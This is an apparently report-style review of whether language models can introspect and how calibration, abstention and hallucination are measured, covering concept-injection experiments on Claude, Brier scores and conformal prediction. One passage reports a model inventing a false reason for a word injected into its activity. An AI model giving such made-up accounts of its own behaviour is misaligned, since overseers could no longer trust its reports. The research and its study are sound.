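1. Lindsey asks a Claude model to "Tell me about" some word, such as "dust", and records the network's internal activity just before the reply.
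2. He subtracts the average activity for other words. What remains is a list of numbers, a vector, that represents the concept of dust.
3. In a new conversation, he explains to the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on some trials.
4. He asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. While the network processes the question and writes its reply, he adds the vector to the activity at one of its layers, the successive stages of computation.
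5. Another model grades the reply. A success has to be coherent, report an injection, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning the concept.

The last condition excludes success that comes from the model reading its own output. A model influenced by "dust" might start writing about dust, read its own words and conclude that something was wrong, but a person could conclude the same from the transcript.

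Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best-performing injection layer and strength. Among the commercial versions of the models, Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make the model say "yes" more often, so a general bias towards agreement does not explain the result.

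Most attempts still failed. The models did not notice weak injections, and strong ones garbled the text or made the injected concept dominate the reply. In one case the injected concept was the ocean, and the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey did not explain injections first and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed. Versions of the models without conversational training were no more likely to report an injection when there was one than when there was not.

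Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model's report can depend on an internal state and still mislead. He forced the model to reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its activity before the forced reply, it was more likely to answer that the word was intentional, and it made up a reason. The report depended on the earlier activity, as introspection requires, but the reason it gave for the word was false.

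Lindsey uses four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, the state must not influence the report through the model's own written output, and the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. The experiments support the first three on some trials. He acknowledges having only indirect evidence for the fourth. He also works at Anthropic, which makes the models, so replication by outsiders would be especially valuable.

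### Explanations that need no introspection

Lindsey describes an earlier case study in which he and his colleagues examined a model whose mechanism for recognising familiar people and things seemed to work separately from the one that retrieved facts about them. Similarly, a librarian can check the catalogue to say whether the library owns a book, but will be wrong if the book has gone missing. Such a circuit might treat the invented *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* as familiar because it looks like the name of a real case. A model could therefore usually answer "Do I know this?" correctly by using a learned rule that never inspects the knowledge itself.

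Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a broader criticism. They argue that introspection in a strong sense requires that the report depend on something the input alone does not reveal, and that the network represent its own states as states, which ordinary processing need not do. If a programmer wrote a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the total activity passed some limit, the rule would detect many injections, but few people would say that it introspects.

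In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activity" and "something odd is going on" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the model's activity alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false alarms. But both often reported that their activity had been changed when only the prompt was odd. Even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the possible answers, they could not reliably distinguish an odd prompt from changed activity.

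Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input words did about as well as the models, so this level of success doesn't require access to that activity. In a three-way choice about whether Llama 3-70B's stored knowledge would dominate when a prompt contradicted it, such a classifier was right 50% of the time and the model 46%.

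This evidence weakens the case for introspection but does not refute it. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because outsiders have no access to its internal activity. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could both name an injected word and copy out the sentence they were reading, so they did not simply confuse the injection with text. But they never had to say whether something odd came from the injection or from the text. Singh and colleagues also say that their strong sense of introspection goes beyond Lindsey's definition, and that a model could probably learn to pass their three-way test without introspecting in that sense.

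### The privileged-access test

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) take a more practical approach and ask what introspection would be useful for. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and then shows them the thermometer. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, but this isn't introspection, because anyone else in the room could do the same.

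They applied this standard to an earlier claim that models could report their own temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the setting, they nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one. Their judgements were no better than chance or another model's judgements of the same sentences.

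The same test works for errors, which interest users more. It compares how well a model predicts its own mistakes with how well another model predicts them from the same information.

1. Record which of a set of questions model A answers correctly, and do the same for model B.
2. Train or prompt A to predict its own successes from the questions. Train or prompt B to predict A's successes, with the same examples.
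3. Swap the roles, so that both models also predict B's successes.
4. Compare how well the models predict themselves with how well they predict each other.

The swap is necessary because one model may be the better predictor of both models' successes. Suppose A predicts its own successes with an AUROC of 0.80 and B predicts A's with 0.83, while B predicts its own with 0.84 and A predicts B's with 0.81. B is the better predictor in both cases, but self-prediction and cross-prediction both average 0.82, so neither model has privileged access to itself.

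Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would correctly answer questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. When the models saw only the question, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These figures are limited evidence, because Llama answers 78.3% of the exam correctly and always predicting success would have done as well as either model. However, Xiao and colleagues also found that Llama had no advantage in predicting its own correctness in other settings. When the models could also see Llama's answer, Qwen judged it better than Llama did, presumably because Qwen answers more questions correctly.

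In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model's internal activity predicts its own correctness better than another model's activity does, but that this advantage is hidden because models tend to find the same questions hard. They trained probes on the internal activity of three small open models to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Some probes read that model's own activity and others read a different model's. Across all questions, the other model's activity was usually about as informative. But the models were right or wrong together on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that detected whether one model would succeed was mostly right about the other too.

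They therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On facts, a model's own activity was now the better predictor by about 5%, in every combination they tried. On mathematics it had no advantage. This makes sense if models know different facts but find the same calculations hard. The 5% may overstate the advantage, because on these questions anything a probe has learned about when the other model is right leads it toward the wrong prediction. The figure also measures what engineers can extract from the network, which the model may not use in its own statements.

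*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence on introspection mixed, which seems right. It describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) uses a stricter test. It compares each model with another that has nearly identical knowledge, to rule out the possibility that a model predicts itself better merely because the other model is so different. Without special training, models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of the similar model. If models have privileged access to their own errors, it is small and so far limited to facts.

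### Which abilities a requirement needs

A lawyer who uses a research tool needs a warning on the answers that are likely to be wrong. A company that uses an agent on its software needs to know beforehand which jobs the agent will probably fail. The first calls for factual self-knowledge and the second for task forecasting, and an auditor can test both from the outside by comparing warnings and forecasts with results. It does not matter to either user whether the system relies on inspecting an internal state, a learned sense of familiarity or a general idea of what is hard.

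The warning can come from a different model than the one that gave the answer. Xiao and colleagues trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model on records of which questions eight models had answered correctly. On MMLU, it predicted which questions Llama3-70B would get right much better than Llama's own confidence did (AUROC higher by 0.265). The comparison is unfair as a test of introspection, because the small model was trained for this and Llama's confidence was not, but that doesn't matter to a supplier choosing between the two. A requirement should therefore apply to the whole system that the supplier sells, since wording such as "The model shall assess its own reliability" would exclude what may be the better method.

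Introspection would also be hard to audit. Concept injection requires access to the network's internal activity, which developers such as Anthropic do not give to outsiders. Even with access, an auditor would have to decide what counts as success, which is disputed. A system that detected every injected concept might also still judge its own answers poorly.

Introspection could matter to a regulator in two situations. The first is when a subject is so new that nobody has records of how models perform on it. Predictors trained on past results carry over less well to new kinds of questions than to new models, so even a weak private signal might help there. The second is when there is a duty to give the real reasons for a decision, which an outside predictor of errors cannot supply.

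## Calibration: what it measures and what it misses

Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. It appeals to regulators because anyone with a set of graded answers can calculate it. But a perfectly calibrated system may not help users find its mistakes. The measured value also depends on how evaluators obtain the system's confidence, which questions they include, and which version of the model they test.

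### Calibration error

Let *f*(*p*) be the share of a system's answers at confidence *p* that are right. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) calls *f* the calibration function. A system is calibrated if *f*(*p*) = *p* for every confidence it uses. If its answers at 90% are right 70% of the time, then *f*(0.9) = 0.7 and the system is overconfident at that level.

The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten bins of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

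ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share right in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|,

where bin *b* holds *n*ᵦ of the *N* answers. A calibrated system scores 0.

Evaluators group answers into bins by stated confidence because few systems repeat the same figure often enough to check it separately, but errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose a system gives half the answers in a bin 81% confidence and gets them all right, and gives the other half 89% confidence and gets 70% of them right. The average confidence and the share of right answers are both 85%, so the measured error for the bin is zero.

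### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does not require grouping answers into bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Giving 50% confidence for every answer results in a score of 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true credence gives the best expected score. Suppose someone has a credence of *p* in an answer and reports *r*. With probability *p* the answer is right and the penalty is (1 − *r*)². Otherwise the penalty is *r*². The expected score is

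*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The reported probability *r* affects only the first term, which is zero when *r* = *p* and positive otherwise. A person with a credence of 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.25 from reporting 0.9. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls the rule strictly proper because any departure from *p* makes the expected score worse.

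Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule would reward false certainty. The argument also applies to a system without credences if *p* stands for how often answers of that kind are right.

In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

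Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the share of right answers at that confidence. Lower is better, despite the name, and a calibrated system scores 0. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers varies across stated confidences, and higher is better. Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the system's overall accuracy. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) writes these three terms as E[(*F* − E[*Y*|*F*])²], Var(E[*Y*|*F*]) and Var(*Y*), where *F* is the stated confidence and *Y* is the outcome.

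### A calibrated system that tells users nothing

Suppose system A gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The first group has a gap of 0.20 and the second has none, so the calibration error is 0.10. The average penalty is 0.25 in the first group and 0.24 in the second, which makes the Brier score 0.245.

System B gives the same 200 answers but assigns 65% confidence to each. Since 130 of the 200 are right, its calibration error is 0. Its Brier score of 0.2275 is also better than A's. But because B's confidence never varies, it doesn't help the user tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

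The table adds two systems, C and D, with the same overall accuracy. C is system A with its 90% confidence corrected to 70%. D gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, of which 95 are right, and 100 at 35%, of which 35 are right. The last column gives discrimination as AUROC, counting a tie in confidence between a right and a wrong answer as half.

| System | States | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
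|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% or 60% | 0.10 | 0.0200 | 0.0025 | 0.2450 | 0.55 |
| B | 65% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| C | 70% or 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2250 | 0.55 |
| D | 95% or 35% | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.1375 | 0.83 |

A rule that calibration error must not exceed 0.05 would reject A and accept the other three, although only D helps much in deciding which answers to check. A supplier could turn A into B in an afternoon by measuring A's overall accuracy and printing that figure under every answer. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes the same problem in sport, where a constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution. An uninformative system can therefore meet any calibration threshold, so a requirement needs a second measure.

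One candidate test comes from *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, which counts a forecast as useful if its Brier score is below the uncertainty term, here 0.2275. A fails because its overconfidence raises its score by more than its small amount of resolution lowers it. B also fails, because its score only equals the uncertainty term. C passes, but by just 0.0025, so a regulator would need to ask for a larger margin.

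Resolution would be a poor requirement by itself because it doesn't measure whether the higher probabilities go to true claims or false ones. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* points out that a forecaster that gives 0% to every true claim and 100% to every false one has the highest possible resolution. Its Brier score is 1, the worst possible, and its AUROC is 0.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

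These formulas need a confidence value for every answer. The three usual sources are token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers. A warning system needs a source that predicts mistakes, whether or not it captures a credence. The details of the test can easily change which source predicts mistakes best.

Token probabilities take little computation to obtain, but some suppliers do not disclose them. Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, though small models answer this badly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Measuring agreement between answers takes more computation because the model must answer each question several times. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a hybrid method called P(True),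 in which the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True".

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence in five small open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probabilities. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. Token probabilities averaged 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. Switching from the bare question to the original prompt also raised the average token-based confidence in the same answers from 0.15 to 0.73.

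In 8 of the 20 combinations, which method did better changed, and sampling error could not explain the change. The count was also 8 for calibration error. Kim and Kang sensibly recommend measuring confidence with the prompt that the product will use and setting any threshold with that same prompt. A supplier could otherwise choose whichever prompt made its system look best.

Their experiment also showed that stated confidence depends only weakly on the answer. When they supplied a correct answer and a plausible wrong one to the same question, stated confidence was on average 5.6 percentage points higher for the correct answer. In 46% of pairs, it was the same for both.

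The choice of method can also reverse the ranking of models. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tests nine methods on five models. The table shows AUROC for two of these methods on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | P(True) | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
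| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.57 | 0.57 |

GPT-OSS-120B ranks last by P(True), where it does little better than guessing, but first by log-probability. GPT-4.1 ranks third by P(True) and last by log-probability. The rankings are not perfectly comparable, because P(True) scored a single answer while the log-probability method picked the most probable of up to four. Still, an auditor's choice of method would change which model they recommended.

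*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with stated confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 very hard science questions. Agreement correlated best with being right (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)). But ranking answers by stated confidence and dropping the lowest first left an average error rate of 0.30 among the rest, against 0.44 when ranking by agreement. Fifty questions are too few to establish either difference.

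### How well calibrated models are

In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were overconfident. They popularised a simple correction, temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence using a single number, the temperature, fitted to labelled examples. This doesn't change the network's top answer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that a well-calibrated language model could lose much of its calibration in preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people rate highly.

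More recent corrections work without access to the scores. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) adds misleading remarks to each question, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer, and checks whether the model changes its answer or its confidence. It then multiplies the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1, which is lower for less stable answers. Across six models and seven classification tasks, this cut average calibration error from 23% to 7%. The correction has to be fitted to labelled examples of each task, so the result is little evidence of how well it would work on a task without them.

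In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) ran the broadest recent test of factual knowledge, covering 29 open models of up to 12 billion parameters and 7,731 facts, such as the country where a person died. For each fact, they put every candidate answer into the same sentence, computed the probability of each complete sentence, and converted the results into probabilities that sum to 1. They repeated this with four other wordings of the sentence. Their version of calibration error uses 20 bins with equal numbers of answers.

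With a single wording, most models were overconfident. The error was 0.114 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.193 for the largest Gemma 3 model. Kissling and colleagues averaged the chosen answer's probability over the five wordings, counting zero for any wording that led to a different answer. This reduced the errors to 0.034 and 0.053. Counting how many wordings agreed worked less well, with a Brier score of 0.153 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.095 for the averaged probability. One reason may be that counting gives 100% confidence whenever a model makes the same mistake five times.

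These errors are low partly because the models chose from a list, and the number of options affected the results. Kissling and colleagues doubt that the figures would carry over to ordinary use, where there is no list. Oddly, inserting "certainly" into the sentence made two of the Gemma 3 models less overconfident.

In most model families, the larger models were better calibrated. Kissling and colleagues find this concerning because the improvement seems to come mainly from higher accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how higher accuracy can improve calibration. If a model always states confidence *q* and is right with frequency *a*, its calibration error is |*a* − *q*|. If two models always state 90% confidence, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 60%, their errors are 0.05 and 0.30, even though they express confidence in the same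 way.

Yang and colleagues compared the calibration of open models in pairs, larger with smaller and those that reason at length with those that do not. They controlled for accuracy in three separate ways: using only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, giving the more accurate model's mistakes extra weight until the two accuracies matched, and having both models judge the same pool of answers. In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one of these controls reversed the ranking by calibration error.

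Such controls can also mislead. A model that is right 80% of the time and always says 80% is perfectly calibrated. But if its answers are reweighted to match the accuracy of a rival that is right 60% of the time and always says 60%, its calibration error becomes 0.20, while the rival's is zero. Reweighting helps researchers find out whether a new model is better at predicting its own errors or just makes fewer of them. An auditor of a product should use the unweighted answers, because a user who reads "80%" needs the product's answers at that confidence to be right 80% of the time.

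Discrimination seems to depend less on size. Kapikiran and colleagues call their measure "Calibration-AUC", but it is AUROC, so a model that gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would get a perfect score of 1. On 1,000 questions from medical entrance exams, GPT-4.1 was right 45% of the time and the much smaller Ministral-3-3B 19%, yet the smaller model's best AUROC was 0.74, against 0.67 for GPT-4.1. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that small models can assess themselves as reliably as larger ones.

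This result is probably too generous to every model, because each model's best method was chosen using the same questions on which the result is reported. An AUROC of 0.74 also does not make a very inaccurate model safe. It would allow Ministral to mark as reliable about half of its right answers and a sixth of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, that would be roughly 95 right ones and 135 wrong ones.

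### Groups and subjects

Good calibration overall can hide bad calibration on a particular subject. Suppose that 100 of system B's 200 answers concern federal law, and 80 of those are right, while the other 100 concern state law, and 50 of those are right. The 65% confidence it gives every answer matches its overall accuracy, but a lawyer who asks only about state law sees 65% confidence on answers that are right half the time.

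Calibration within groups requires *f*(*p*) = *p* to hold separately for each group. To meet this requirement, B would have to assign 80% confidence to its answers about federal law and 50% to its answers about state law, which would improve its Brier score from 0.2275 to 0.205. The requirement therefore rules out assigning the same confidence to every answer when groups differ in difficulty. It does not ensure discrimination within a group, since B could still assign 50% to every answer about state law.

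The groups could be subjects, languages or kinds of patient, and they can overlap. Multicalibration means being calibrated on every one of a large collection of overlapping groups. A supplier that chose its own groups could leave out the ones where its product does badly. Each group also needs enough test questions, which makes the audit larger.

A model's calibration can differ substantially between subjects. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) estimates confidence by asking each question several times and averaging the stated confidence over the attempts that gave the most common answer. Before any special training, calibration error was 17.6% on benchmarks similar to the training ones and 30.5% on others. Training reduced the errors to 9.7% and 18.2%, so the error on unfamiliar benchmarks was still almost twice as large.

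### Conformal prediction

A different approach, conformal prediction, outputs a set of answers that will contain the right one with a chosen probability. It works with any model that can score candidate answers. For example, a hospital could use it to build a diagnostic tool whose list of possible diagnoses includes the true one at least 90% of the time.

1. The hospital collects 99 past cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training the model.
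2. For each case, it computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high result means that the truth would have surprised the model.
3. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as a cut-off.
4. For a new patient, the tool lists every diagnosis whose result is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, and when it does, the true diagnosis is on the list. The model doesn't have to be calibrated or even good for this to hold, though a poor model will produce long lists.

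This guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new and old cases were equally likely to come in any order. The assumption fails if the hospital starts treating different patients or a new disease appears. The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. A tool could include the true diagnosis for 95% of patients with common conditions and 50% of those with rare ones and still reach 90% overall, so conformal prediction alone does not solve the problem of groups. The method is hardest to apply to chatbots, because an open question has no complete list of possible answers. The answers a model generates may not include the right one, whatever the cut-off.

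### Noise in the world and ignorance

A confidence of 50% can come from two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a coin and a pack of cards. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the world, such as the result of tossing a fair coin, which earlier tosses don't help predict. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard pack is 1 in 52, but an unknown pack might have duplicates or missing cards. Each card drawn reduces this uncertainty.

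Calibration does not distinguish ignorance of a settled fact from uncertainty about an outcome that isn't settled yet. Suppose a legal tool gives a 50% chance that a party will win next month's trial and a 50% chance that *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* is a real case. Both figures might fit well-calibrated records, but a lawyer can search to find out whether the case exists, while she can only prepare for either result at trial. On settled facts, like those in the test by Kissling and colleagues, all the uncertainty is ignorance. The Brier score's "uncertainty" term doesn't separate the two kinds either, since it depends only on the share of right answers.

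Manchingal and colleagues argue that a single probability cannot fully express ignorance. They favour ranges of probability or sets of distributions, known as credal sets. For the unknown pack, a system might put the chance of the ace between 0 and 10%, and narrow the range as cards appear. They report that such methods were more accurate, better calibrated and better at recognising unfamiliar inputs than several alternatives. They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, so the results are weak evidence about language models that write open answers.

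They also claim that conformal prediction basically captures noise and not ignorance. This seems too strong, because the prediction sets grow when a model is ignorant, as long as the calibration cases exposed that ignorance. But the method has no way to detect that a new case is unlike all the calibration cases. In practice, ranges are also harder to audit than single probabilities. Test results can show that a system's 80% was too high, but almost any result is compatible with "between 20% and 90%", so a supplier could protect itself by making every range wide.

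### When the model's knowledge changes

A calibration test covers one version of a model, but suppliers release new versions often. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a method of estimating confidence keeps working as a model learns. They used snapshots that the developers of three open models saved during initial training. For the two Olmo 3 models, they trained the method on snapshots from 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through and tested it on snapshots from 40% to 100%.

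On trivia questions, the method transferred with an AUROC of 0.88 for the smaller Olmo model and 0.86 for the larger. Much of that may reflect which questions are easy, since models tend to get the same common facts right at every stage and the same obscure ones wrong. When Wang and colleagues reused an early snapshot's confidence for the later ones, without looking at the later models or their answers, AUROC still exceeded 0.8.

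They therefore built "knowledge contrast sets" of questions that one snapshot answered correctly and another answered wrongly. Reused confidence does no better than chance on these sets (AUROC 0.5), because each question gets the same score for its right answer as for its wrong one. For the larger Olmo model, the method trained on early snapshots fell to 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 that always trusting the later snapshot would have given. A method trained on the later snapshots reached 0.83. A method that needs no training, which bases confidence on how much probability the model gave to equivalent versions of its answer, reached 0.81. The advantage of training on the later snapshots largely disappeared on biomedical questions, where both trained methods did badly.

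Snapshots are an imperfect stand-in for product updates, because a model's knowledge probably changes much more during initial training than between two releases. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the percentages stay accurate. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study on this by Hasegawa and colleagues, in which editing a model's knowledge made its token-based confidence too low.

The same experiment weakens the case for using a separate model to supply the warnings. Wang and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter checker that Xiao and colleagues had trained to predict other models' mistakes. The checker roughly matched the best method on the contrast sets for the smaller Olmo model, apparently because it could answer many of the questions itself. It fell clearly behind for the other two models, which could answer more of them. A supplier that relies on a checker would have to improve it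 along with the main model. An auditor would have to repeat the test after each update. The test would have to include enough questions on which the old and new versions differ, because out-of-date confidence figures could score well on an ordinary test.

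## Declining to answer, and the incentives against it

A system with a usable measure of confidence can abstain, which means declining a question or handing it to a person when its confidence is too low. Abstaining is in one way easier than stating a percentage, because the system's confidence only has to fall on the right side of a threshold. But most of the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing. A rule that encourages abstention also has to guard against systems that decline too often, sometimes because their owners want them to.

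### When it pays to answer

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and deducts *L* points for a wrong answer. If a system's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To put the threshold at a chosen value *t*, the tester sets the penalty at *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score is then (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), so answering pays exactly when *p* exceeds *t*.

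For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the system should decline. At 90% confidence, the expected score is +0.6, so declining loses as much expected score as answering does at 60%. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9.

The right threshold depends on the use. Someone who wonders what an acronym stands for may accept a guess made with 50% confidence, while a lawyer citing a case may want at least 99%, which means a penalty of 99 for a wrong answer. Some official texts say a system should operate only when it is sufficiently confident, but that rule is incomplete until someone chooses *t*.

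Like the Brier score, this scheme gives a system no reason to exaggerate its confidence, but it does not make that confidence accurate. An overconfident system will still answer too often, like the models that accepted too many contracts in the experiment by Barkan and colleagues.

### Why pretraining produces invented facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented facts to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

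They compare writing true statements with the apparently easier job of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are valid ones of the kind found in the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. A language model can serve as the sorter if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

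error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, is a measure of miscalibration: the difference between how often the model's own text and the training text fall above the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make it small.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.005. If the model sorts birthday claims wrongly 10% of the time and *δ* is close to zero, at least 19% of its responses about birthdays will be false. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to sort spellings almost perfectly, but no pattern reveals a birthday that was not in the training text. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong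 dates.

An earlier theorem estimates how many facts of this kind a model will invent. It uses an idea from Alan Turing about things not yet seen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply this to facts. For at least 99% of training sets,

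rate of invented facts ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny for a large training set and for subjects in which falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

Suppose half of the claims in a model's training text about who ate what for lunch, where and when, appear only once. About half of the lunch claims that people write in future will then be new, so a model that matches the way people write must give about half of its probability for lunch claims to ones it has never seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and nearly all the possible ones are false, so about half of the lunch claims it generates will be false.

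The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The training documents contain no errors and at most one fact each, and come independently from a world that does not change.
- There are far more possible falsehoods than facts.
- No unseen claim is much more likely to be true than the others.
- The model writes without a prompt.

Assuming error-free training data is generous, since errors would presumably make matters worse. The limit on facts per document is more doubtful, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that allowing several facts per document might reduce the minimum rate of invention. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that respond to prompts.

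*Innovation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that the framework counts a statement as true only if the source of the documents contains it. A model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Strictly, then, the theorem sets a minimum on how often a model makes new claims, and those claims are false only to the extent that the model can't work out which ones are true.

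It also explains the *Mata* case less well than one might expect. Kalai and Vempala mention the lawyers' fine in their introduction but argue that references to publications usually appear many times in training text, so it is not statistically necessary for a model to invent them. They suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity for storing details. Most court decisions that lawyers cite probably also appear many times in training text, so the same argument would apply to them.

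### How abstention escapes the theorem

A regulator could require both well-calibrated stated confidence and few invented claims without contradicting the theorem. In the theorem, calibration means that the model produces each kind of claim about as often as people write it. A chatbot can lack that kind of calibration and still be right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

Abstaining can reduce the theorem's minimum to zero by increasing the miscalibration term. A model that declines whenever it has not seen the relevant fact gives no probability to unseen claims. People constantly make new claims, so the model no longer writes as they do and is heavily miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that has a fixed database of answers and a calculator, prints "I don't know" in response to everything else, and so never invents a fact. OpenAI's *Why language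 models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

Putting more examples of "I don't know" into the training text would not be enough to stop a model from inventing answers. In the extended version of the theorem, a calibrated model declines about as often as the people who wrote the text did, and still invents answers to the other questions it has no facts about. It has to learn to decline more often than they did, in the training that follows pretraining.

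### Why grading rewards guessing

The second stage of the argument is about this later training and the tests developers use to judge it. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the penalty *L* and the threshold are both zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know".

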